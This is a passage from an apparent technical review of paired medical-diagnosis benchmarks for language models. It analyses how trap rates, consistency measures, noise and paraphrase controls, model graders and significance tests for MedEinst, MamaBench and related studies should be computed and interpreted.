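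Adewuyi and colleagues use the same name in MamaBench and cite Chen and colleagues as its source. They also define "diagnostic fixation" just as strictly, as a correct base diagnosis that the model then repeats for the altered case. But their formula divides the number of "only base right" pairs by the number of pairs with a correct base case, which gives the any-error trap rate. It therefore counts a model as fixated even if the model wrongly changed its diagnosis from pneumothorax to pneumonia. In *MamaReason* they keep the formula but describe it more accurately, as the failure rate on altered cases among pairs whose base case was right.

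The difference is large. For GPT-5, Chen and colleagues report a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a robust accuracy of 15.78% and a trap rate of 51.87%. These three figures are enough to recover the rest:

- Repeats: 51.87% of 54.30% is 28.2% of all pairs.
- Third diagnoses: 54.30 − 15.78 − 28.17 leaves 10.4% of all pairs.
- Any-error trap rate: (54.30 − 15.78) / 54.30 = 70.9%.

Taken literally, the abstract implies a figure of 70.9% for GPT-5, about 19 points higher than the 51.87% in the table. GPT-5's 51.87% on MedEinst and the 25.6% that Adewuyi and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 on MamaBench measure different quantities. The MedEinst figure to compare with the MamaBench result is 70.9%, though the cases and the models would still differ.

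The choice of rate can also change which model looks better, as with three models in the MedEinst table. The same arithmetic works for every model in that table. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest published trap rate of the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested without an agent system.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lingshu-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 54.3% | 42.1% | 14.9% |
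| Robust accuracy | 15.8% | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| Repeats, share of all pairs | 28.2% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Third diagnoses, share of all pairs | 10.4% | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| Persistence trap rate | 51.9% | 43.0% | 36.7% |
| Any-error trap rate | 70.9% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Repeats / (repeats + both right) | 64.1% | 59.4% | 63.2% |

GPT-5's persistence trap rate is nine points higher than Claude's, although the two models fail on the altered case almost equally often after a correct base diagnosis. When they fail, GPT-5 repeats the old diagnosis more often than Claude does. Lingshu-7B repeats the old diagnosis least often but has the highest failure rate. Its trap rate is low partly because its wrong answers are spread across other diseases, which is no safer for a patient with an embolism.

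The last row of the table excludes third diagnoses. It follows the "memorization ratio" from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021), which divides the number of old answers by the total number of old and new answers. Lingshu-7B is level with GPT-5 on this measure. When either model gives one of the two competing diseases for the altered case, it picks the old one a little under two thirds of the time. For the narrow question of whether a model prefers the old diagnosis to the new one, this ratio is arguably better than either trap rate, because a model can't improve it by naming irrelevant diseases. However, it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong, so it could only supplement the others.

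### Does the trap rate add anything to plain accuracy?

The any-error trap rate always equals 1 − (robust accuracy / baseline accuracy), so it adds no information to the two accuracies. It could still be a useful way to present them if it showed something that the error rate on altered cases alone did not.

MamaBench (Adewuyi and colleagues) allows a test because it reports all four outcome counts for some runs. One run combined GPT-4o with the paper's full system for looking up reference texts and guiding the diagnosis. It got both cases right in 107 pairs, only the base case in 60, only the altered case in 32, and neither in 18. The trap rate is 60 out of the 167 pairs with a correct base case, or 35.9%. The error rate on all altered cases, ignoring the pairing, is also 35.9% (60 + 18 = 78 out of 217).

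The overall error rate on altered cases is a weighted average of the error rates after correct and wrong base diagnoses, so if it equals one of them, it must equal the other. GPT-4o failed on 18 of the 50 altered cases whose base case it had got wrong, or 36.0%. It therefore failed on altered cases at about the same rate whether or not it had diagnosed the base case correctly. Its accuracy was 77.0% on base cases and 64.1% on altered ones. If the two results were independent, it would be expected to get both right in 107.0 pairs, and it did so in 107.

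Four of the runs with published counts show the range:

| | Both / only base / only altered / neither | Any-error trap rate | Error rate, all altered cases | Error rate, altered cases after a wrong base diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain look-up | 94 / 61 / 36 / 26 | 39.4% | 40.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, full system | 107 / 60 / 32 / 18 | 35.9% | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| MamaReason, direct answer | 116 / 48 / 31 / 22 | 29.3% | 32.3% | 41.5% |
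| MamaReason, reasoning first | 138 / 42 / 21 / 16 | 23.3% | 26.7% | 43.2% |

Adewuyi and colleagues adapted MamaReason from Gemma 4 31B. When it reasons before answering, its trap rate is 23.3%, compared with an error rate of 26.7% on all altered cases. It was much more likely to fail an altered case if it had also failed the base case, which is the opposite of the pattern a trap would produce. This is probably because it knows some areas of medicine better than others. Across the eight runs in the two papers for which Adewuyi and colleagues published counts, the trap rate never exceeds the error rate on altered cases by more than 0.7 points. For these runs, accuracy on altered cases could replace the trap rate without any loss of information.

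### How fixation can hide in the four counts

These figures don't rule out fixation in the models, because two tendencies shift the counts in opposite directions and can cancel out. A model that knows one topic well and another badly will get both cases right in many pairs and neither right in many others. A model that gives the same answer to both cases in a pair will get exactly one right, provided that answer is correct for one of them.

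Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a benchmark has 100 pairs. A model gets both cases right in 25 pairs, where it has learned the topic well, and both wrong in another 25, where it hasn't learned the topic at all. In the remaining 50 it gives the same answer to both cases despite the edit, choosing the old diagnosis in 25 pairs and the new one in the other 25. It therefore gets 50 base cases and 50 altered cases right, and both cases right in 25 pairs, which is the number expected if its results on the two cases were independent. The trap rate and the error rate on altered cases are both 50%, even though changing the decisive finding made no difference to the answer in half of all pairs.

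A second model could have the same four counts without ever repeating a diagnosis, if all 25 of its failures after a correct base case were third diagnoses. Telling the two models apart requires a count of repeats. GPT-4o's 60 failures on MamaBench could include anywhere from 0 to 60 repeats, so its persistence trap rate could be anywhere from 0% to 35.9%. On MedEinst, 73% of GPT-5's equivalent failures were repeats.

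Counting repeats of the old diagnosis is necessary, but a high count can have more than one cause. The builders chose two diseases that resemble each other, so the old diagnosis is nearly always the most plausible wrong answer to an altered case. A model that has no bias toward either disease but can't reliably distinguish them will also give the old diagnosis fairly often.

### Tests with only two answers

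The difference between the trap rates disappears if a model can answer only yes or no, since it has no third option. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) studied such a task in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. Each pair consists of two clinical notes that differ by one sentence. Only one contains a planted medical error, and a model has to say whether each note contains an error. They tested 15 open-weight models on four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese.

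They use an *independence ratio* to check for a link between the two answers:

independence ratio = share of pairs with both right / (accuracy on notes with an error × accuracy on notes without one)

A ratio of 1 means that the two answers succeed or fail independently. A ratio below 1 means that the model gets both right less often than expected from its accuracy on each. The ratio falls when the verdict depends on the scenario, so that a note that looks suspicious in one version also looks suspicious in the other. A general habit of saying "error" does not lower the ratio, because the two accuracies in the denominator already reflect it. The ratio was below 1 for all 60 combinations of model and test set, and averaged 0.73. GPT-5 mini, tested on one set for comparison, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs. Independence would have given 47.1%, so its ratio was 0.90.

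The same formula gives a ratio of 1.00 for the GPT-4o run on MamaBench and 1.05 for MamaReason when it reasons first. These ratios may mean that the shared text influences a model's diagnosis less than its verdict of "error" or "no error". They may also reflect differences between the models, or the fact that MamaBench edits often change several findings and leave less text in common.

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme result with real patients. It uses intensive-care records to pair patients who look alike on the measurements most relevant to a disease that only one of them has. A model has to say for each patient whether the disease is present. GPT-4o was right 68% of the time but got both patients right in only 37% of pairs.

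If the 68% averages over the two patients in each pair, then 136 of the 200 answers in 100 pairs are right. The 37 fully correct pairs account for 74 of these, which leaves 62 right answers among the other 63 pairs. Nearly all of those pairs therefore have exactly one right answer, so GPT-4o must have given the same answer for both patients. Across their tests, Yu and colleagues found models much better at recognising that a disease was absent than that it was present, so the repeated answer was probably "no" in most of these pairs. This is a kind of persistence, but a preference for "no" is different from a preference for a common disease over a rare one.

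*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows how a model's accuracy limits the number of pairs it can get entirely right. If a model gives *a* correct answers across *n* pairs, it has both answers right in at least *a* − *n* pairs (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2. GPT-4o's accuracy of 68% on SUP-MIMIC meant that it could have had both answers right in 36% to 68% of pairs. It did so in 37%, almost the minimum.

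Johnson and Marasović also propose *relative consistency*, a score that shows whether a model gets more or fewer pairs right than chance would give at its accuracy. They consider every way of distributing the model's correct answers over the cases and calculate the share that would give no more fully correct pairs than the model actually has. A value near 100% means that hardly any of these arrangements would give more fully correct pairs, and a value near zero means that almost all of them would.

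In tests by Gardner and colleagues, the parser that had a default attachment for phrases such as "with forks" got both versions right 17.3% of the time, and a reading-comprehension model scored almost the same on its own test, 17.6%. But the parser was right on 55.3% of single sentences, and the reading model on only 40.1% of single questions. The parser's relative consistency is close to zero, while the reading model's is 97.8%. One would expect a low figure for the parser, because a default answer fits one version of a sentence and fails on the other.

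Relative consistency treats all cases as equally difficult, so a model can get a low value merely because the altered cases are harder. The independence ratio avoids this by using a separate accuracy for each half of the pair. It cannot be calculated for MedEinst because Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy on altered cases. GPT-5 diagnosed both cases correctly in 15.78% of pairs. In the pairs where it got the base case wrong, it may have diagnosed anywhere from none to all of the altered cases correctly, so its accuracy on altered cases lies between 15.8% and 61.5%. If that accuracy was about 29%, GPT-5's successes on the two halves were unrelated, as GPT-4o's were on MamaBench.

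### A denominator that differs between models

The trap rate is calculated only from pairs whose base case the model diagnosed correctly, so the set of pairs differs between models. GPT-5's rate on MedEinst is based on about 2,920 pairs, while the rate for Llama3-Med42-8B, a small medical model with a baseline accuracy of 6.51%, is based on about 350. Those 350 are probably the patients with the most obvious clues, and their altered versions may be easier or harder than average. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more susceptible to the trap than weaker ones, but they are comparing rates measured on different sets of patients.

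The denominator also affects comparisons between two versions of one system. On MamaBench, GPT-4o got only the base case right in 61 pairs with plain look-up and in 60 with the full system. The trap rate fell from 39.4% to 35.9% because the number of correct base diagnoses rose from 155 to 167. The full system did improve on plain look-up, getting both cases right in 13 more pairs. An intermediate version had more trapped pairs than plain look-up (62 with only the base case right), but its trap rate was still lower, at 38.0%.

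A model's trap rate can get worse when the model improves. Suppose a model diagnoses 50 of 100 base cases correctly and fails on the altered versions of 20 of them, for a trap rate of 40%. After an update, it also correctly diagnoses 20 difficult base cases that it used to miss, but its answers to the altered cases don't change. If it is wrong on the altered versions of 12 of these newly diagnosed cases, its trap rate rises to 32 out of 70, or 46%, even though its robust accuracy rises from 30% to 38%.

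One remedy is to divide by all pairs. *Beyond Accuracy: Measuring Bias Acknowledgment in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing models with misleading hints. It counts the trials in which a hint turned a right answer into a wrong one and divides by the total number of trials, which is the same for every model. But this favours weak models, because they have fewer right answers to lose. On MedEinst, GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis in 28.2% of all pairs and Llama3-Med42-8B in 2.9%, mainly because Llama3-Med42-8B rarely got the base case right.

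A fairer comparison of two models would use only the pairs whose base case both diagnosed correctly. Both models would then be scored on the same cases, although these would still be easier than average. This requires each model's answer to each case, which summary tables don't include.

### The reverse rate

Models make mistakes on ordinary cases too, so a trap rate of 35.9% is less alarming than it would be if the expected rate were zero. The same counts can be used to calculate the reverse rate, which is how often a model gets the base case wrong when it diagnoses the altered case correctly.

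reverse rate = only altered right / (both right + only altered right)

GPT-4o with the full system correctly diagnosed the less typical patient in 139 pairs, and in 32 of these it misdiagnosed the supposedly typical one, a reverse rate of 23.0%. These errors would not be called traps, but 23.0% would have been GPT-4o's trap rate if the labels "base" and "altered" had been swapped on every MamaBench pair. For MamaReason with reasoning first, the reverse rate is 13.2% and the trap rate is 23.3%.

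The two rates share the "both right" pairs, so the trap rate is higher than the reverse rate exactly when the model is less accurate on altered cases than on base cases. For GPT-4o the gap is about 13 points, and this is the part of the trap rate that needs a special explanation. The model may be fixating on the usual diagnosis, or the altered cases may simply be harder, because the new disease is less familiar or the edited findings point to it less clearly. The reverse rate can't distinguish between these explanations, but if it is as high as the trap rate, it shows that there is no gap to explain.

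Separating difficulty from fixation also requires measuring clinicians' accuracy on both halves of each pair and recording which wrong answers a model gives. Gardner and colleagues ran a similar check of human accuracy on their contrast sets. Greater difficulty should produce more errors of every kind, including diagnoses that fit neither half, while fixation should mainly lead the model to repeat the diagnosis from the other half.

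### Nine counts

The four outcomes are too coarse for this, and adding a fifth for repeats only partly solves the problem. "Only altered right" also combines models that gave the same answer twice with models that changed their answer. In Case 100473, a model that answers "embolism" both times is as unaffected by the edit as one that answers "pneumothorax" both times, but neither trap rate counts it because its base diagnosis was wrong.

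A benchmark should therefore sort each of the two answers into three groups: the old diagnosis, the new diagnosis, and anything else. That gives nine counts, from which a reader can calculate every score in this section:

| | Altered case: old diagnosis | Altered case: new diagnosis | Altered case: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base case: old diagnosis** | Old diagnosis twice | Both right | Third diagnosis |
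| **Base case: new diagnosis** | The two swapped | New diagnosis twice | Neither |
| **Base case: anything else** | Neither | Only altered right | Neither |

The most informative comparison is between "old diagnosis twice" and "new diagnosis twice". A model that gave the old diagnosis twice in 300 pairs and the new one twice in 280 would be overlooking the edits without much preference for either disease. Counts of 300 and 40 would mean that the model favours the old diagnosis, which would need explaining. MedEinst suits this comparison because its filter selected patients for whom the two diseases were almost tied.

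Getting the nine counts for MedEinst would take almost no work, because every key is one of 49 disease names. MamaBench would need some extra work because its answers are free text, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judges whether each one matches the key for its own case. The judge would also have to compare each answer with the key for the other case in the pair, raising the number of comparisons per model from 434 to 868. Blank or unreadable answers should be counted separately, because *MamaReason* treats them as wrong diagnoses, so they can enter the trap rate.

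Zhang and Beheshti recommend that benchmarks report, beside the usual scores, the independence ratio and the share of pairs in which the model gets both cases right. Both can be calculated from the nine counts. Publishing the answers to individual pairs would be even more useful, because readers could then compare models on the same patients and work out how much of a difference between two trap rates is due to chance.

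## Separating trapped answers from noise, wording and answer format

A model that misses an altered case may have kept its diagnosis from the original case, but the error can also have other causes. The model might answer correctly on a second try, or if the same facts were worded differently. It may reach its output limit before naming a diagnosis, or name the right one in a form that the grader rejects. These failures don't show how the model weighs evidence, and each needs its own control.

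### Asking the same question twice

A language model picks each word from a range of probable ones. Testers usually set its temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice, to zero, so that it always takes the most probable word. Its answers can still vary. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of repeated runs by clinical AI agents, cites research that traces part of this variation to rounding. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. A different order can produce tiny rounding differences, which can change the word the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

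Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave five models 9,346 pairs of descriptions of emergency patients, based on records from a Boston hospital. The two descriptions in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and the models rated urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5. To measure noise, Young and Matthews ran 500 descriptions twice through Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero. The two ratings differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%). Swapping sex and name changed 11.7% of this model's ratings, so noise seems to explain very little of that effect.

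The control covered only one model, though, and ran on a different hosting service from the main experiment. The study also seems to include an accidental repeat test of all five models. In one condition, Young and Matthews tested whether removing the name, age and sex from both versions and making the pronouns neutral reduced bias. The clinical details were already identical, so the two versions should have become the same text, and any difference between their ratings should be noise.

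| Model | Ratings that differ when sex and name differ | Ratings that differ when both versions are blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For three of the five models, the ratings differed about as often, or more often, when nothing distinguished the two versions. Blinded descriptions contain less information and may be harder to rate consistently, so these figures could overstate the noise in the main experiment. Even so, the 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash can't be applied to other models.

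The direction of the changes is still informative. When DeepSeek-V3.1 saw the patient's sex, it rated the woman as less urgent than the matching man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. With blinded descriptions, the ratio was 1.00. Noise should produce changes in both directions about equally often, so a lopsided count is harder to attribute to noise than a high one. The same applies to a diagnostic benchmark if the model gives both cases the old diagnosis in far more pairs than it gives both the new one.

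A model's accuracy can stay the same across runs while the list of trapped pairs changes, for example if five right answers turn wrong and five wrong ones turn right. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, ran each model three times and found that the standard deviation of a reasoning model's accuracy was at most 0.45 percentage points, but this doesn't show that individual answers were stable. Differences in wording may not matter. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models rarely gave the same text twice, even at low temperature, though the meaning stayed close.

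A paired benchmark could run every base case twice and count how often a model that was right the first time is wrong the second time. This repeat rate has the same denominator as the any-error trap rate and estimates what that rate would be if the edit changed nothing. Running the altered cases several times would also help, because repeating the old diagnosis in nine runs out of ten is stronger evidence of fixation than repeating it in five.

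### Rewording the case

A model can give the same answer every time to one wording of a case and a different answer when the case is reworded. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every edit to a prompt changes both the fact being tested and the wording. To separate the two effects, the study compared edits to a patient's sex with paraphrases that should not change the answer.

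They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of exam-style questions, after removing those in which the patient's sex mattered. In one version of each question, they swapped every gendered word. In another, GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) as the swap had. Two models based on DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered the original and both versions.

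Besides counting changed answers, Yang and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities for the four options moved. If P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of option k before and after the edit, and M(k) is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k))

The measure is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It registers changes in the model's confidence even when the answer stays the same, such as a fall from 95% to 85%.

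| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by the sex swap | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Answers changed by the paraphrase | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Difference | 0.8 points (p = 0.272) | 1.4 points (p = 0.038) |
| Mean divergence after the sex swap | 0.101 | 0.041 |
| Mean divergence after the paraphrase | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| Difference | 0.005 (p = 0.285) | 0.009 (p = 0.016) |

The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the swap had a larger effect than the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap (a resampling method explained below) for the changed answers and a paired t-test for the divergence. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the smaller model would seem to base about one diagnosis in seven on the patient's sex. Subtracting the paraphrase rate leaves about 7 questions out of 919, which could easily be chance. For the larger model, it leaves about 13 questions, a small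 but probably real effect.

Yang and colleagues reworded 100 patient descriptions and tested whether models changed their answers about whether the patient could manage at home. One model changed 6% of its answers when they reworded 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they reworded 60%. A light paraphrase used as the control for a heavy clinical edit would therefore make the edit's effect look larger than it is.

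They then reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study that was built on those 100 descriptions and reported that models react to a patient's gender and style of writing. They tested four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures, for a total of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really".

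Repeat runs alone would not have supported this conclusion. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling of the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than the paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

A control this strict might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also swapped the patient's sex and asked whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a large effect, but with 100 descriptions it could miss a modest one. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the meaning. One of theirs turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might read as slightly worse. Such changes raise the rate at which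 paraphrases alter the answer, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

### When the edit is meant to change the answer

Swapping the patient's sex in these questions should not change the answer, so a changed answer is an error, and it makes sense to subtract the rate at which answers change after a paraphrase. The same subtraction would be a mistake for the persistence trap rate in diagnostic pairs, where the answer should change and the error is keeping the old diagnosis. Instability makes a model leave its old diagnosis, which can lower the trap rate.

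The control has to compare how often the model keeps its diagnosis. A tester would take the base cases that the model got right, reword each one by as much as the clinical edit changes it, and count how often the old diagnosis survives. Two invented models show why this helps:

| | Keeps the old diagnosis after rewording | Keeps the old diagnosis after the clinical edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
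| Model A | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Models A and B both have a persistence trap rate of 50%. Model A rarely changes its answer when only the wording changes, and it does so in many cases when the new finding is added, though still too few. Model B changes its answer only slightly more often for a new finding than for new wording. Rewording leaves the correct answer unchanged, yet Model A makes an error in 5% of reworded cases and Model B in 40%. These error rates also give a rough floor for each model's any-error trap rate.

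Rewording the altered case tests whether the trap depends on one phrase. In Case 100473, the altered version could mention "a blood clot in a deep vein" instead of a "deep vein thrombosis (DVT)". If the model diagnosed embolism in half of such rewordings, its original error would be better evidence of sensitivity to phrasing than of a fixed belief. The base case could say "one of my lungs once collapsed by itself", which would keep the fact but remove one of the two mentions of "pneumothorax". If the model then dropped the diagnosis, it was probably relying on the word.

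Writing a paraphrase that changes as much text as the edit is easy for MedEinst, which changes one line, but would be harder for MamaBench pairs that change several findings. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis, 153 of 157 paraphrases came close enough to the size of the edit when it changed up to 5% of the tokens, but only 43 of 196 did when it changed more than 20%. A clinician would also have to check that each paraphrase left the evidence as strong as before.

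### Answers that never arrive

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi and colleagues show how much a paired score can change depending on how unfinished answers are handled. Their model had up to 3,000 tokens to reason about the case and give its diagnosis in a format that a program could read. If the program found no usable diagnosis, it ended the reasoning and gave the model up to 512 more tokens to answer. The text already written stayed the same, so they could score each case before and after this step.

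The first pass failed in 94 of the 434 cases. The model reached the limit in 92 of these and got stuck repeating itself in the other two. The failures affected 22% of cases but 38% of pairs, because a pair is unusable if either answer is missing.

| How the answer was obtained | Pairs with both correct (of 217) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with unfinished answers counted as wrong | 98 | 45.2% |
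| Reasoning, with the last stated diagnosis used for unfinished answers | 129 | 59.4% |
| Reasoning, with the model made to finish | 138 | 63.6% |
| Direct answer without reasoning (a separate run) | 116 | 53.5% |

Reasoning looks 8.3 points worse than answering directly or 10.1 points better, depending on how unfinished answers are treated. An earlier setup was even more misleading. It produced 193 unusable answers and a robust accuracy of 17.1%, compared with 50.7% for direct answers in the companion run.

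The gain from finishing could have come from extra thinking. To check, Adewuyi and colleagues wrote rules that searched the unfinished reasoning for phrases such as "let's go with" or "the most likely diagnosis is" and took the last diagnosis stated this way. The rules found a diagnosis in 75 of the 94 failures, and 67 of these diagnoses matched the model's later answer. Scoring the stated diagnoses, without letting the model write anything more, recovered 30 of the 40 pairs that finishing had recovered.

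In most of these cases, then, the model had already chosen a diagnosis but had not given it as its final answer. In one unfinished text, it repeatedly wrote "Let's go with gastroschisis", a birth defect in which the bowel lies outside the abdomen, and then checked for alternatives again. But the extra step sometimes changed the diagnosis. In one case, the model switched from juvenile arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, and the grader accepted the new answer.

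The 67 out of 75 may be slightly too high, because Adewuyi and colleagues developed their rules on these same texts. When they applied the rules unchanged to an earlier version of the model, 58 of 75 extracted diagnoses matched. The other 19 failures in the main run contained no clear choice, so not every unfinished answer contains a hidden diagnosis.

Unfinished answers to altered cases can also inflate the any-error trap rate. The number of pairs with exactly one correct answer fell from 89 to 63 after the extra step. Excluding pairs with missing answers would not solve the problem, because the model may run out of space mainly on hard cases. A benchmark report should include the number of unusable answers for the original and altered cases separately, and the scores before and after any attempt to recover those answers.

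### Grading by another model

Claude Opus 4.5 grades the free-text answers on MamaBench. For example, it has to judge whether the answer "varicella" matches the key "Chicken pox". Adewuyi and colleagues told it to accept different names for the same condition but to require any qualifier that would change treatment.

The grader accepted "varicella" but rejected "a benign ovarian cyst" where the key was a particular type of benign ovarian tumour. In the case of a woman with postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), the grade depended on a qualifier. The model wrote in its reasoning that the most likely diagnosis was "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy", meaning that her blood was failing to clot, and the grader accepted this version. But when the model had to finish its answer, it wrote only "postpartum hemorrhage", which the grader rejected.

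Strict grading is reasonable here because a woman whose blood won't clot needs different treatment from one whose womb has failed to contract, but the model had identified the cause and then left it out. This was a base case, so the rejection removed the pair from the trap rate. If the same thing had happened in an altered case after a correct base diagnosis, it would have counted as a trap.

The grader was also inconsistent, even at temperature zero. Adewuyi and colleagues compared two versions of MamaReason and found that the grader gave different verdicts on identical answers to the same case six times when the models answered directly and five times when they reasoned first. The two versions differed by only six pairs when they reasoned, so the grader could account for much of that gap. Saving the verdict for each case and answer, and reusing it when the answer recurs, would remove this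 source of noise.

Two clinicians reviewed 35 cases, most of which the grader had marked wrong. One clinician disputed nine of the grader's verdicts and the other disputed two. The grader had marked the answer wrong in every disputed case. This suggests the grader is too strict, but the clinicians could see its verdicts, and they agreed with each other on only two of the disputed cases.

Wider evidence on model graders is mixed:

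- **Agreement with experts.** *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of them, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.
- **Comparison with human graders.** *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a panel of models matched the original expert panel's scores better than a second human panel did, though the second panel rescored only 30 cases.
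- **Leniency.** In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model graders judged responses appropriate more often than the stricter of two independent clinicians did, by 14 to 32 percentage points.
- **Synonyms.** *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found the opposite fault. Its grader sometimes treated medically equivalent terms as a mismatch and marked sound statements as unsupported.

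Graders err in both directions, so no standard correction will fix a score. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately on each criterion. For a paired benchmark, this would mean having clinicians who can't see the grader's verdict check synonyms and qualifiers separately, in base cases and in altered ones.

Small grading errors also distort scores on pairs more than scores on single cases. Suppose a grader independently rejects 5% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model that diagnosed every case correctly would have a robust accuracy of about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) and an any-error trap rate of 5%.

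### How much a difference of ten pairs means

Even with perfect answers and grading, a benchmark of 217 pairs is only a sample of the pairs that its writers could have written. In *MamaReason*, for example, an earlier version of the model, from before its final stage of training, got both cases right in 113 pairs when it answered directly and in 123 when it reasoned first. The second count uses the last stated diagnosis in place of any unfinished answer. The difference is 10 pairs, or 4.6 percentage points.

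Reasoning got 26 pairs right that direct answering had missed, but got 16 wrong that direct answering had got right, for a net gain of 10. The other 175 pairs didn't change.

A bootstrap estimates how much the difference would vary with another sample of pairs:

1. Give each pair a score of +1 if reasoning gained it, −1 if reasoning lost it and 0 if nothing changed.
2. Draw 217 pairs at random from the original 217, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
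3. Add up the scores and divide by 217 to get a new difference.
4. Repeat this many times (Adewuyi and colleagues did so 20,000 times) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The resulting interval is −1.4 to +10.6 points, so reasoning may help considerably or do slight harm. A simple formula gives nearly the same interval. The standard error is √(42 − 10²/217) / 217, or about 3.0 points, and 4.6 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is −1.2 to +10.4. The draw has to use whole pairs because the two cases share most of their text and robust accuracy depends on both.

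McNemar's test uses only the 42 pairs that changed. If the two methods were equally good, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 16, in either direction, would be 0.164. That is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, which would require a split of at least 28 to 14.

The same difference of ten pairs could be much stronger evidence if it came from 12 gains and 2 losses, which would give a p-value of about 0.013. Benchmarks therefore need to publish gains and losses as well as totals. On MamaBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both cases right in 132 pairs on its own and in 141 with the full look-up system, but Adewuyi and colleagues do not say how many pairs changed in each direction. A difference of nine would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 17 pairs had changed, for instance 13 gains and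 4 losses. In *MamaReason*'s comparisons of direct answers with reasoning, 38 to 44 pairs changed.

The bootstrap and McNemar's test can disagree near the significance threshold. For the final version of MamaReason, the same comparison gave 27 gains and 14 losses. The bootstrap interval, +0.5 to +11.5 points, just excludes zero, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.060. This result is suggestive at best, particularly because Adewuyi and colleagues ran several comparisons and did not correct for multiple testing.

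Trap rates need a slightly different bootstrap because their denominator also changes. Each resample of pairs needs a new count of both the correct base cases and the failures among them. GPT-4o's any-error trap rate of 35.9% on MamaBench comes from 167 pairs, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 43%.

MedEinst is large enough to keep sampling uncertainty small. GPT-5's persistence trap rate of 51.9% comes from about 2,920 pairs, so its confidence interval is only about 50% to 54%. But resampling the pairs can't reveal an error that affects all of them. If the form-like layout of the cases makes models overlook the changed line, it will do so throughout the benchmark without widening the interval.

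## Whether the answer keys and the vignettes can be trusted

A wrong answer key is another error that resampling can't reveal. If the original diagnosis is still the better one after the edit, a model that repeats it is right, but the benchmark counts the model as trapped. The vignettes may also mislead, because they present a case much more tidily than a real patient would.

### Approving a diagnosis and reaching one

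To approve the answer key for an altered case, MedEinst's three judges (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) only had to find it plausible and likely. Chen and colleagues also had the same models diagnose these cases without seeing the keys, so readers can compare how often the models approved a key with how often they reached it themselves.

Every pair needed at least two of the three votes, so on average the judges approved at least 67% of the keys. When the same models diagnosed the altered cases themselves, they gave the keyed answer much less often. Among pairs whose base case they had diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 gave the keyed diagnosis for 29% of the altered cases, DeepSeek-R1 for 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20%. Chen and colleagues do not report results for the other altered cases, but even if the models got all of those right, their average over all altered cases would be only 63%.

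Chen and colleagues would attribute the gap to fixation, meaning that the models recognise the evidence only when someone points to the answer. But the gap would also appear if many answer keys were acceptable diagnoses rather than the best ones. To distinguish these explanations, someone has to diagnose the altered cases without seeing the key.

The physicians' review does not do this either. Four board-certified physicians with more than eight years' experience reviewed a random sample of 1,500 pairs, answering seven yes-or-no questions, including whether both cases were plausible, whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. Of these pairs, 96.1% passed.

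The physicians also agreed well with each other. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

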